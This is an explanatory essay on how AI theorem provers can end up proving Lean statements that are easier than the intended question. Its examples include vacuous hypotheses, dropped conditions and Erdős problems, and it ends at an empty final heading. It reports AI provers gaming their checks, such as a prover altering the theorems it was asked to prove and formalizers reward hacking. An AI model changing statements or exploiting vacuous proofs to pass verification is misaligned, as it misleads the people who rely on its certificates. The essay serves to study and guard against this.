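# The pressure on AI provers to choose formal statements that are easy to prove

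## What a machine-checked proof certifies and what it leaves open

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. It takes a theorem and its proof, both written in the program's formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. Until recently, people wrote both. AI systems now write such proofs in large numbers, and some also write the theorem, starting from a question in ordinary English. An accepted proof shows that the theorem holds as written, but not that the theorem matches the English question. An AI system that writes both can therefore pick a theorem that is easier to prove than the right one. The result would be a *convenient formalization*, a formal theorem that misses the meaning of the question and that prevailed because it is easier to prove. How serious this is depends partly on what an accepted proof guarantees,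 which this section examines in the proof assistant Lean because much of the work on AI provers uses it.

### What Lean checks

Four parts of a Lean file matter here. A definition fixes what a term such as "prime number" means. An axiom is an assertion the file takes for granted. A statement is a claim, and a proof is the argument for it. The example below adapts one that *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) gave to language models as a pattern to follow. In English, the argument is that the cat is blue and whoever is blue is nice, so the cat is nice.

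```lean
axiom Animal : Type
axiom cat : Animal
axiom Blue : Animal → Prop
axiom Nice : Animal → Prop
axiom fact : Blue cat
axiom rule : ∀ x : Animal, Blue x → Nice x

theorem cat_is_nice : Nice cat := rule cat fact
```

The first four lines set up the vocabulary: there are animals, the cat is one of them, and an animal may be blue or nice. The next two lines are the premises. In the last line, the statement `Nice cat` comes before `:=` and the proof comes after. The proof applies the rule to the cat and supplies the fact that the cat is blue.

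The *formal statement* is more than the two words `Nice cat`. It includes the definitions and axioms on which they depend, since the words mean nothing without them. (In ordinary mathematics authors rarely declare axioms of their own. They import definitions from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and write their premises as hypotheses inside the theorem.)

Lean checks proofs with its kernel, which the Lean reference manual describes as minimal because it only checks proof terms, fully spelled-out proofs in Lean's core language. For each theorem, the kernel works out what the supplied proof proves and accepts the theorem if the result matches its statement. People seldom write whole proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that search for pieces of a proof, and if a faulty tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it. The same is true of an AI prover, so nobody has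 to trust it or understand how it found the proof. The online book *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check Lean proofs independently.

As the example shows, one loophole is that anyone can declare an axiom. Lean has three standard axioms, which experts regard as harmless, and a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on. The list also exposes unfinished proofs. Authors mark a gap with `sorry`, which uses an axiom that, according to the Lean manual, can prove anything.

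Faults in the checker, such as a bug that makes it accept a false theorem, are a different problem from a wrong statement and have different remedies.

### Two jobs, and who does them

Getting from an English question to an accepted proof takes two jobs. The *formalizer*, a person or a system, turns the question into a formal statement, and the *prover* searches for a proof of it. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) distinguishes the two jobs by what makes each hard. The prover's difficulty is search. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so a language model can guess thousands of times and the kernel rejects every bad guess. The formalizer's difficulty is getting the meaning right, which the kernel cannot check. Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed, with `sorry` in place of the proof, but this shows only that the symbols fit together.

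In the most cautious of the three arrangements in use, a person writes the formal statement and puts it in a trusted file. A Lean tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes that same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this arrangement for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI and proof competitions with large rewards.

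In the second arrangement, one AI system writes the statement and another proves it. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline for problems that come without an answer. A solver proposes several answers in ordinary language, a formalizer writes a formal statement that a given answer is correct, and a prover tries to prove that statement.

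The third arrangement is *unified generation*, in which one model writes the statement and the proof together. It became practical only recently. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 work in which models such as GPT-4, doing both jobs at once, produced a successful proof only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and most systems of that period kept the jobs separate. Unified generation seems to give a model the most room to choose a convenient formalization, because the same model that needs a proof decides what to prove.

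### Faithfulness, and why it has no single answer

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same thing as the informal question. Kim and colleagues treat faithfulness as independent of the proof's validity, which the kernel checks. A proof can be valid even though the statement it proves is unfaithful, and a faithful statement may have no proof because the conjecture is false.

Faithfulness is harder to pin down because many questions don't have exactly one correct formal version. One logic puzzle in the same study includes the question "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The premises establish that the weather was sunny and imply that Alex did not get sunburnt. If the question means whether sunburn implies sun, the answer is trivially yes, because it was sunny anyway, but if it means whether both things happened, the answer is no. The puzzle's official answer assumes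 the second reading, but a careful person could defend either. Another premise, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts", was formalized as a claim about some person in one run and about every person in another, which changed what followed from it.

Mathematics has some of this, but less. Stating a question in a formal language requires decisions that the informal version doesn't. In Lean, dividing any number by zero gives zero, and so does taking the logarithm of zero, because the library's functions must return a value for every input. The lecture describes a project that ran into this with square roots. The formula exp(½ log x) equals √x for every positive x. At x = 0, Lean's convention makes the formula exp(0), which is 1, while the square root of zero is 0, so whoever writes the statement has to decide whether to include zero.

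More than one formal statement can be faithful to the same question, and some can be much harder to prove than others. A statement is unfaithful if no fair reading of the question supports it.

### Four ways to get it wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted unfaithful formalizations into four kinds in an experiment on whether models game the translation. The cat example illustrates each kind below.

| Kind | Example |
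|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "Every blue animal is nice" becomes "some blue animal is nice". |
| Fabricated axiom | The file asserts "the cat is friendly", which no premise mentions. |
| Omission | "The cat is blue" never makes it into the file. |
| Contradiction | The file asserts both that the cat is blue and that it is not. |

Mistranslation, the broadest kind, also includes reversing an implication, dropping a "not", using the wrong predicate ("loves" for "likes") and putting arguments in the wrong order. The most blatant way to fabricate an axiom is to assume the conclusion itself, which reduces the proof to a single step.

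Some of these errors help the prover and others hurt it. A theorem gets easier to prove when its assumptions become stronger or its conclusion becomes weaker, and harder when the reverse happens. Leaving out a whole premise can never make the conclusion easier to prove, since the prover has less to work with. But Kim and colleagues also count dropping a condition inside a premise as an omission, and this makes the assumption stronger. If "every blue animal is nice" becomes "every animal is nice", the cat is nice whatever its color. Replacing "every" with "some" hurts the prover in a premise and helps it in a conclusion. Fabricated axioms only add to what the prover may assume. A contradiction among the assumptions lets it prove any claim in standard logic, including both the answer and its opposite.

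The hypotheses of a single theorem can contradict each other. The lecture's example starts from the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A faithful version assumes that a number p is prime and greater than 2, and concludes that p is odd. The faulty version assumes that p is prime and equal to 4. No number satisfies both assumptions, so there is no case to check, and Lean accepts the theorem. It would also accept the conclusion that p is even. A statement that holds in this empty way is *vacuous*. The lecture names the theorem `primes_are_odd`, so a reader who looked only at the name and saw that Lean had accepted the proof would not notice the mistake.

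### Twelve candies

Lin and colleagues give a less extreme example of how ordinary the error can look. The problem is to find how many children share twelve candies if each child gets four. The answer is three.

Write *a* for the place in the formal statement where the proposed answer goes. A faithful statement could be:

12 = *a* × 4

With 3 in the slot this is true and easy to prove. With any other number it is false, and no prover, however capable, will find a proof. The formalizer in the example wrote something else. It asked only whether *a* divides 12:

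there is a whole number *k* such that 12 = *a* × *k*

The formal statement no longer contains the 4. An answer of 3 can be proved with *k* = 4, and an answer of 6 can be proved with *k* = 2, but 5 fails because it does not divide 12. In all, six answers are provable (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), and five of them are wrong. The fault was discovered because two different answers passed on a problem that has only one correct answer.

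The lost condition was part of what the prover had to show, so losing it weakened the conclusion and made the theorem easier to prove. The proof for 6 is valid, since 6 does divide 12, but it fails as a *certificate*, meaning an accepted proof that someone offers as evidence for an answer. An accepted proof can also fail to support a correct answer. The certificate for 3, the right answer, shows only that 3 divides 12, which would be just as true if each child had received two candies.

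Sometimes the formal statement looks fine and the trouble is in the answer. Lin and colleagues mention the problem "find all real *x* such that *x*² = 4", in a set-up where the prover supplies the answer. The prover can answer "the set of all *x* such that *x*² = 4". Lean accepts this because the two sets are the same, but the answer only restates the problem. The English question implied that the answer should list the numbers, and the formal statement didn't require this.

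### Which parts a person has to read

A formal proof may run to thousands of lines, but the reader can skip most of them, including the intermediate lemmas, which are smaller results on the way to the main theorem. The kernel has checked that each lemma is proved and that the main theorem follows. An oddly stated lemma is at worst useless, because if the kernel accepts a proof of the main theorem that relies on it, the lemma was good enough.

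Someone still needs to read the final statement, its hypotheses, and every definition it uses, directly or through other definitions. The Lean Language Reference recommends this to anyone who doubts that a theorem means what it appears to mean, and warns particularly about custom notation. It also lists human error in the trusted statement among the risks that remain after every mechanical check has passed.

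A case from the Lean community's forum shows why the definitions matter. In *Understanding output of Lean web interface*, Grechuk (2025) reported that he had asked Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, to formalize his proof that *y*² + *x*³*y* + *z*³ + 3 is never zero for whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. After about 30 hours it returned a long Lean file whose main theorem had the right conclusion but also had two hypotheses, `CubicResidueProperty` and `Buell3Property`, which the file defined elsewhere and did not prove. Sébastien Gouëzel, another participant, pointed out that a complete proof would have to prove both. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard added that nobody could judge the theorem without seeing the definitions, because if `Buell3Property` were defined as 2 + 2 = 5, anything would follow. Grechuk had read the definition and was asking only whether the proof checked out. A less careful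 user could easily have missed that the theorem depended on unproved hypotheses, and Lean's list of axioms would not have helped, since a hypothesis inside a theorem is not an axiom.

Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, suggested in the same discussion that authors put the bare statement in its own file, with no special notation, no imports except Mathlib, and as few new definitions as possible. This reduces what a person has to read, but it still leaves Mathlib's own definitions. There were 134,678 of these in July 2026, according to the lecture, and nearly everyone relies on the people who wrote and reviewed them.

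Even a short statement can be hard to judge. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a later thread that Rute (2025) opened, Timothy Chow distinguished famous conjectures from the ordinary theorems of a new paper. A famous conjecture needs one good formal version, which many experts can examine at leisure. For an ordinary theorem, Chow thought, the average referee would find it very hard to check that the Lean version matches the paper's, even with an honest and helpful author. AI developers work at a much larger scale. Machines formalized 1.64 million problems for Goedel-Prover, an open prover, far more than any group of referees could read.

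## The argument, premise by premise

The worry about convenient formalizations rests on four premises:

1. A question in ordinary language has many candidate formal statements.
2. Some unfaithful candidates are easier to prove than the faithful ones.
3. Acceptance depends more on a checked proof than on faithfulness.
4. The prover influences which candidate goes forward.

The conclusion is that unfaithful statements will make up a larger share of the certificates than they did of the candidates.

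The premises don't assume a motive. They apply both to a model that knowingly picks an easy statement and to a pipeline that makes several good-faith translations and keeps whichever one it can prove. Each premise is open to a reasonable objection.

### How many statements fit one question

A model that formalizes a logic puzzle invents every predicate and axiom itself, so it has much freedom in how to state the problem. It has much less in ordinary mathematics, because Mathlib already defines prime numbers, groups and continuous functions. Two competent people who formalize the same textbook exercise will usually write nearly the same statement. Kim and colleagues also draw this contrast, calling the gap between valid proofs and faithful translations especially acute in logic puzzles, where no library constrains the translation.

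Research problems leave more room for interpretation than exercises do. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed during the twentieth century. Part of problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Exact density exists only if this share settles down as one counts higher. If it keeps fluctuating, upper and lower density are the highest and lowest levels it keeps returning to. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and that the lower-density version remains open. The word "density" could therefore be formalized in three ways, each with a different outcome, and Mathlib could not have settled which one Erdős meant.

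A formalizer can also go wrong when the question is clear. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, all built on Mathlib, in which contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. At least 83 percent of those were translation errors, in which the informal text was accurate and explicit but the formal version didn't match it. In other cases the text left something out. Erdős problem 978 concerns whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind, and people trying to formalize it found that the question needed several extra conditions, including that the number *k* in it is greater than 3 and not a power of two. Mathematicians often leave out trivial exceptions because their readers will supply them, but a formal statement has to include them.

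So the objection is sound for exercises that use only library terms, but it weakens when a question needs new definitions, as research questions often do. The same collection includes 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its conjectures need but Mathlib doesn't yet have.

### Which errors survive the search for a proof

A random translation error is more likely to make a theorem false or unprovable than to make it easier to prove. If most errors are of this kind, unfaithful candidates should be harder to prove on the whole, and the argument fails. Kim and colleagues allow for this by defining *formalization gaming* to cover only unfaithfulness that makes a proof succeed where a faithful statement would not have been proved. They attribute mistranslations that block a proof to limited ability.

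The objection may well be right about the errors that formalizers make, but certificates contain only the errors in statements that a prover managed to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a useful example because the faithful version is known to be hard to prove.

| Unfaithful version | What the error does | Can a prover prove it? |
|---|---|---|
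| Every even number is the sum of two primes | Makes it false, since 2 is not such a sum | No |
| Every sum of two primes is even | Makes it false, since 2 + 3 = 5 | No |
| Every even number greater than 6 is the sum of two different primes | Makes it at least as hard as the original | No more easily than the original |
| Every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes | Restricts the range | Yes, by checking each case |
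| Some even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes | Weakens the conclusion | Yes, since 4 = 2 + 2 |
| Every number that is both even and odd is the sum of two primes | Makes the hypotheses contradictory | Yes, because no such number exists |

Even if a formalizer made all six errors equally often, only the last three would appear in the certificates. The search for a proof discards errors that make a statement false and keeps those that make it easier to prove. Someone who saw only the certificates would therefore find that every error had made the theorem easier.

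The filter works this way only if the system is looking for proofs. Many projects on open problems also accept disproofs, since these settle a conjecture just as well. In those projects, the first two rows of the table also pass the filter. A system could "disprove" Goldbach's conjecture by proving that 2 is not the sum of two primes, and Lean would accept the proof.

The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* run AlphaProof, an AI prover, on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs. When people inspect its successes, they regularly find that most come from faulty statements, but the 291 known errors make up only about 4 percent of the collection. That figure leaves out unnoticed errors, so the comparison is rough, but faulty statements seem far more common among AlphaProof's successes than in the collection as a whole. Contributors wrote the faulty statements in good faith, without trying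 to make them easy, and human reviewers approved them.

The argument needs unfaithful candidates as a group to yield proofs more often than faithful ones do. It isn't enough that *some* unfaithful candidates are easy to prove, because others are false and can't be proved at all. Suppose a question has ten candidates, of which five are faithful, four are false and one is trivial. A prover that succeeds on half of the faithful candidates will prove 2.5 of them on average, along with the trivial one, so the unfaithful share falls from 50 percent of the candidates to 29 percent of the proved statements. If the question is so hard that the prover succeeds on only 2 percent of the faithful candidates, the unfaithful share rises to 91 percent. The premise is therefore plausible for hard questions but probably false for easy ones.

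One large study of open problems, which are hard questions, fits this pattern. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of an AI agent, Aletheia, on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language rather than Lean, so people had to judge whether they were correct. Of the 200 answers that the graders could definitely mark right or wrong, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50, or 79 percent of the correct answers, answered some other reading of the problem, often a trivial one.

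Most of these misreadings arose because nobody had given the agent the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often took a technical term in another of its accepted senses. In a few cases the website, or Erdős himself, had misstated the problem. The study shows that easier readings are common among open problems and that a check for correctness doesn't filter them out. It doesn't show how much the selection added, because the counts don't include how many of the 137 wrong answers were attempts at the intended question.

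### What earns acceptance

People can read the formal statement before they accept the proof, and they do so for prominent results. On November 30, 2025, Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told the Lean community's forum that Harmonic's Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124. Within an hour, Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem had to confirm first that the formal statement was right. About three hours after the original post, Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that the AI had solved the easier one. He said its proof didn't appear to settle anything about the harder version, which was the one in the original paper. The formal statement also contained an unintended hypothesis, but according to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof didn't need it.

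AlphaProof Nexus, another AI prover, resolved 44 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work for number sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026), which turns the same set of conjectures into a test for language models, reports that people reviewed all 44 formal statements and found none unfaithful. This is the best evidence against the argument, because a machine had translated the conjectures. *OEIS Open* also says that at least some translations in the full set are probably unfaithful. If so, selection did not visibly favor them here. The sample is small, though. If 6 percent of such results rested on unfaithful statements, a sample of 44 would still contain none about one time in 15.

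Expert reading takes a lot of time and effort. Feng and colleagues had only a few dozen answers to well-known questions, and specialists were available to check them. They still found that the longest and hardest step was the last one, checking whether the literature already contained each solution and whether the solution addressed the intended problem. Their count of meaningful successes was well above 13 before that step, and it kept falling as outside experts looked at the results.

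During training, a model makes far more attempts than anyone could read, and a program assigns the rewards. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications, formal statements of what software must do. If a verified proof earns the most credit, a vacuous specification that passes can outscore a meaningful one that fails. The project therefore gives no reward for `ensures true`, which places no requirement on the program's output, or for `requires false`, a condition no input can meet. These correspond to an empty conclusion and contradictory hypotheses in a mathematical statement.

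Designers can also reward faithfulness directly. *FormaRL* (2025) trained a formalizer by rewarding statements that compiled and that a language model judged to match the original problem. Removing either condition led to severe reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. With both conditions, a manual review of 100 samples found no sign of reward hacking. The claim that acceptance depends mainly on the proof is therefore true of only some pipelines. How much a faithfulness check helps depends on how many convenient formalizations it fails to reject.

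### How a prover affects the choice

Operators can instruct a prover to report failure when it finds no proof, and the models that Kim and colleagues tested usually did so. Honest reports protect the user only if the process stops after a failure. Many pipelines instead generate a new translation and try again, stopping at the first candidate with a proof. Each reported failure then helps to rule out a harder statement, so the prover influences which statement is chosen even though it writes none of them.

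Provers sometimes change the statement they are given. *GAR* (2025) trained an open prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, together with a second model that writes new problems for it. The prover could revise its own attempts, and in one version of the experiment the researchers removed the penalty for altering the theorem. The prover began to simplify its theorems, and by the fourth training step it had changed 74 percent of them at least once. With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40 percent. These figures count all altered statements, some of which may have been harmless. They don't measure how often a user accepted a false certificate. Even so, the experiment is fairly direct evidence that rewarding proofs can teach a prover to change the theorem it was asked to prove.

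People can remove this kind of influence by fixing the statement before the proof search and mechanically protecting it from change. Adamczewski and Bloom use such a locked statement for each conjecture in their benchmark. They enforce it with comparator, which also rejects any submission that redefines a term the theorem depends on.

Locking does not remove selection across a list of problems. If someone runs a prover on several hundred locked statements, its successes will cluster on the easy ones, including statements that are easy because their author made a mistake. Problem 124 is a mild case, in which the easier version was already in the collection. Aristotle did not choose that version, but it was the one Aristotle could prove and so the one that made news.

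### How much follows

*Some shift toward unfaithful statements* follows almost by arithmetic whenever unfaithful candidates yield proofs more often than faithful ones and later checks don't remove the excess. On easy questions, unfaithful candidates can lack this advantage, and certificates may then be more faithful than the candidates were.

*A shift large enough to matter.* How much shift a user can tolerate depends on what the certificates are for. *OEIS Open* accepts the risk of some unfaithful statements and still considers its test useful for comparing language models, which seems reasonable, since every model faces the same faulty statements. Someone who relies on a single theorem, say a proof that a control system is safe, has no other statements to average over. The size of the shift depends mostly on how far the faithful statement is beyond what the prover can prove.

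*Near-certain unfaithfulness.* This is true by definition when a prover cannot prove any faithful version of a question, since every certificate it produces for that question is then unfaithful. As a general claim about AI provers it is wrong, as the 44 reviewed OEIS results show. But a user usually can't tell from the certificate whether the prover could have proved a faithful version. When an AI proves something that has been open for decades, it makes sense to reread the formal statement before accepting the result.

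### Erdős problem 123: when the literal reading is the easy one

A formal statement can stay close to the words of the question and still not be faithful to it. In Erdős problem 123, the literal reading gives the convenient formalization.

The problem comes from Erdős and Lewin's *d-complete sequences of integers* (1996). It concerns three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that are pairwise coprime, meaning that no two share a factor larger than 1, and all products of their powers, *a*ᵏ*b*ˡ*c*ᵐ, where the exponents may be zero. The question is whether these products form a *d*-complete sequence, which means that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct terms, none of which divides another. With 2, 3 and 5, for example, 11 is 5 + 6, and neither divides the other.

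Copies of the problem's page on Bloom's site differ slightly. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 123*, a formal version from the Formal Conjectures collection, has the wording "three integers which are pairwise coprime", with no lower limit. Colin Snyder, who built an AI system called Star Fleet, quotes the page with the condition *a*, *b*, *c* ≥ 1, as does an online explainer called *Problem 123*. Both wordings allow the number 1, which makes the literal claim false. If all three numbers are 1, they are pairwise coprime because they share no factor larger than 1. Every product is then 1, so the only sum of distinct products is 1, and no large number can be reached.

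The literal claim fails for less extreme choices too. If two of the numbers are 1, the products are the powers of the third, and the smaller of any two powers divides the larger, so no sum can have more than one term. If exactly one number is 1, the question reduces to the two-number version. According to Chen and Yu (2023), in *On d-complete sequences of integers, II*, that version is true only for 2 and 3. Among triples that contain a 1, then, the literal claim holds only for 1, 2 and 3.

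A system that earned credit for settling problem 123 could submit the all-ones example as a disproof. Lean would accept it and it would match the published wording exactly, but mathematicians would learn nothing from it. If someone had locked the literal wording in advance, this disproof would be the only result a prover could honestly obtain.

Snyder reports that Star Fleet instead proved a Lean theorem whose statement is named `IntendedStatement` and requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 1. This is the same kind of edit that the Goldbach table warns about, an added hypothesis that restricts the range, and an automatic comparison with the published wording might well flag it as an error. But here the edit removes an easy disproof and keeps the hard question.

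A *charitable reading* departs from the wording of a question, or settles an ambiguity in it, to recover what the asker meant. A convenient formalization makes the proof easier by departing from that meaning. Either can take the form of an extra hypothesis, so we can't distinguish them by the form of the edit.

The evidence for what problem 123 meant comes from people who had no stake in Star Fleet's proof. Chen and Yu took the three numbers to be at least 2 in their own work on the problem. Google DeepMind's formal version, which was online by March 2026 and predates the proof, also requires numbers greater than 1, with a note that the problem would otherwise reduce to the two-number case. The name `IntendedStatement` is not further evidence, because whoever writes a theorem can call it anything. A good statement also does not establish that the rest is correct. Snyder claims that the proof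 is complete, but a reader would still have to check how the file defines coprimality, the set of products and *d*-completeness.

Difficulty is a useful but imperfect clue to which reading of a problem is meant. Where an Erdős problem contained several candidate questions, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, which they note was usually, but not always, the hardest.

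Sometimes no one can tell what a problem's author intended. In the forum thread on problem 124, Bloom wondered whether Erdős had written the easier version by mistake, but called this pure speculation. Feng and colleagues met a related difficulty with problem 75. Aletheia solved the problem as stated on Bloom's site, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned that Erdős's formulation in that paper was flawed only after consulting outside experts.

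The charitable edit to problem 123 requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 1. A formalizer could turn it into a convenient edit with a small change, by requiring them to be 3, 5 and 7 instead. This added hypothesis would also rule out the all-ones example, and Erdős and Lewin proved the resulting theorem in 1996.

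## How selection favors easy statements without any intent

Convenient formalizations can arise from ordinary mistakes, without any intent, when a pipeline keeps only the statements that a prover manages to prove. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives two faulty translations of one exam problem. The problem states an equation linking the terms of a sequence to their running sum, and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that consecutive terms always differ by the same amount. One translation lists "the sequence is arithmetic" among its hypotheses, so the conclusion follows immediately. The other sums terms 0 to *n* − 1 instead of terms 1 to *n*, and no prover can prove the result. A careless person could make either mistake, but the pipeline could keep only the first translation.

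### A formula for the filter

Suppose a formalizer writes many candidate statements for one question and a prover tries each of them. Three numbers determine how faithful the certificates will be:

- *q* is the share of candidates that are faithful.
- *f* is the chance that the prover proves a faithful candidate.
- *u* is the chance that it proves an unfaithful one.

A candidate picked at random is faithful and gets a proof with probability *qf*. It is unfaithful and gets a proof with probability (1 − *q*)*u*. The faithful share of the certificates is therefore

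*qf* / (*qf* + (1 − *q*)*u*)

The denominator is the average chance of a proof across all candidates, so the faithful share falls below *q* exactly when faithful candidates are harder to prove than average. Since there are only two kinds of candidate, this happens exactly when *u* is greater than *f*.

The same result is often easier to use as a ratio. Proof search multiplies the ratio of faithful to unfaithful statements by *f*/*u*, whatever the ratio was before.

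The value of *u* is an average over errors that make a theorem false and errors that make it trivial, both of which appeared in the Goldbach examples. If three errors in ten make the theorem trivial and the other seven make it false, *u* is 0.3. Both cases below use that value, and all their numbers are invented.

| | Hard problem | Textbook problem |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful share of candidates (*q*) | 90% | 60% |
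| Chance of proving a faithful candidate (*f*) | 2% | 80% |
| Chance of proving an unfaithful candidate (*u*) | 30% | 30% |
| Faithful certificates per 1,000 candidates | 18 | 480 |
| Unfaithful certificates per 1,000 candidates | 30 | 120 |
| Faithful share of certificates | 37.5% | 80% |

The formalizer does much better on the hard problem, where nine in ten translations are faithful. Yet most of the certificates are for unfaithful statements, because the prover can rarely prove a faithful statement and the few unfaithful ones are comparatively easy to prove. About 93 percent of the 952 discarded candidates are faithful, so a discarded candidate is more likely to be faithful than a certified one.

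On the textbook problem, a proof is evidence that the formal statement is faithful, because the prover succeeds on most faithful statements and fails on most unfaithful ones. Only 30 percent of the statements it fails to prove are faithful, so a failure suggests that the translation is wrong.

### What retries change

A single attempt at the hard problem yields a certificate less than 5 percent of the time, so a user would usually see that the attempt failed. The possible outcomes below assume that the pipeline instead retries with new translations until it finds a proof, and that the attempts are independent.

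| Attempts allowed | No certificate | Faithful certificate | Unfaithful certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 61.1% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| 50 | 8.5% | 34.3% | 57.2% |

Retrying raises the chance that the user receives a certificate, to about 91 percent with 50 attempts, but the chance that the certificate is faithful stays at 37.5 percent. These figures assume that the formalizer writes a new statement for each attempt, which locking the statement prevents. They also overstate the effect of retrying if the formalizer tends to repeat itself, because 50 near-copies of one translation offer fewer chances of a mistake that makes the statement easy to prove.

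Retries also change the mix of certificates when a system works through a list of problems. Suppose the list has 100 problems like the hard one and 100 like the textbook one. With one attempt each, the system produces about 65 certificates, of which 77 percent are faithful. This is slightly above the candidates' average of 75 percent because almost all the certificates are for textbook problems. The few for hard problems are unfaithful as often as before. With up to 50 attempts each, nearly every problem gets a certificate and the faithful share falls to 60 percent. An auditor who reported only the overall share would miss how much less faithful the certificates for hard problems are.

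Lin and colleagues found a related pattern in competition mathematics when they ran three openly available formalizers on problem sets of increasing difficulty. On the harder sets, provers proved fewer of the statements, and a larger share of the proved ones were unfaithful. Lin and colleagues suggest that formalizers are less able to preserve the meaning of complex problems, which corresponds to a lower *q*. A lower *f* would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many candidates were faithful before the proof search. Their test can't measure this because it checks for two different answers that both pass Lean, so it detects errors only in statements that the prover can prove.

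### Proving first and checking the meaning afterwards

The idea of using proof as a first filter is older than today's provers. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy proposed a general reasoning system based on autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language. According to *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026), one component would generate candidate formalizations, and another would keep only those it could prove and then check whether their meaning matched the informal text.

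Szegedy also co-authored *Don't Trust: Verify* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Lin and colleagues place it among the pipelines that separately formalize and try to prove each proposed answer. They also cite it for checking for vacuous statements with contradictory hypotheses, so the people who built these pipelines knew early on that a proof could succeed for the wrong reason.

The filter matters more when a system uses proofs to choose among answers. A faithful statement of a wrong answer is false and can't be proved, so any certificate for a wrong answer must come from an unfaithful statement. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, a small language model answered each of 630 competition problems eight times, and all eight answers were wrong on a third of the problems. Any certificate for one of those answers would have been misleading.

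Proving first has a practical advantage when checking the meaning takes a lot of work, for instance because a person has to do it. On the invented hard problem, it reduces the number of statements to read from 1,000 to 48. Most of those 48 are unfaithful, whereas 90 percent of the original 1,000 were faithful. The same statements would get through if the meaning were checked first, provided that a candidate has to pass both tests and neither test affects the other.

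The outcome depends on how well the meaning check separates faithful statements from unfaithful ones. Like proof search, the check multiplies the ratio of faithful to unfaithful statements by some factor. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 859 formal statements that experts had labeled, and the best result was 85.8 percent correct. If a judge were that accurate on both faithful and unfaithful statements, it would pass 85.8 percent of the faithful ones and 14.2 percent of the others, improving the ratio about sixfold. On the hard problem, this would raise the faithful share of certificates from 37.5 to 78 percent, still below the 90 percent that the formalizer achieved before any selection. Undoing the effect of proof search would require improving the ratio fifteenfold.

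Even this calculation may be too favorable, because it assumes that the judge spots unfaithful statements equally well whether or not they are easy to prove. A dropped condition, like the missing 4 in the candy problem, can be easy to overlook and can also make the theorem easier to prove. If such errors are common, the judge will do worse on proved statements than on a random sample.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

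Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. In each, people optimize a measurable proxy for what they want. For an AI prover, the proxy is an accepted proof, and the goal is a proof that answers the original question.

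The closest match is the *regressional* mechanism, which occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. For example, a basketball team that picks its players by height alone will get some who play badly. Similarly, some provable statements are provable for the wrong reason. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest mechanism to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". The selection formula applies Bayes' theorem, so someone who knew *q*, *f* and *u* could use it to discount each certificate. But *f* is hard to estimate for a problem that nobody has solved.

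Picking tall players still gives a better team than picking people at random, but on the hard problem, picking proved statements gives a worse result than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes when selecting on a measure becomes less useful and when it becomes harmful, using a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare, the Goodhart effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The result doesn't apply directly to provability, which isn't a sum of this kind. But a formal statement can also contain a very large error, since one contradictory hypothesis can give even an open problem a one-line proof.

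The *causal* mechanism applies when the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length yields longer answers without making them better. Similarly, in a mixed collection of problems, proved statements may tend to be more faithful because simple questions are easier both to translate and to prove. This correlation would not imply that rewriting a particular statement to make it easier to prove also makes it more faithful.

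In the *extremal* mechanism, optimization leads into unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds. Filtering a fixed pool of candidates rarely reaches such cases, since it can only choose among statements the formalizer already writes. Training can go further because it changes what the formalizer writes. The *adversarial* mechanism requires an agent that manipulates the proxy, but selection can favor easy statements without one.

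### How training repeats the filter

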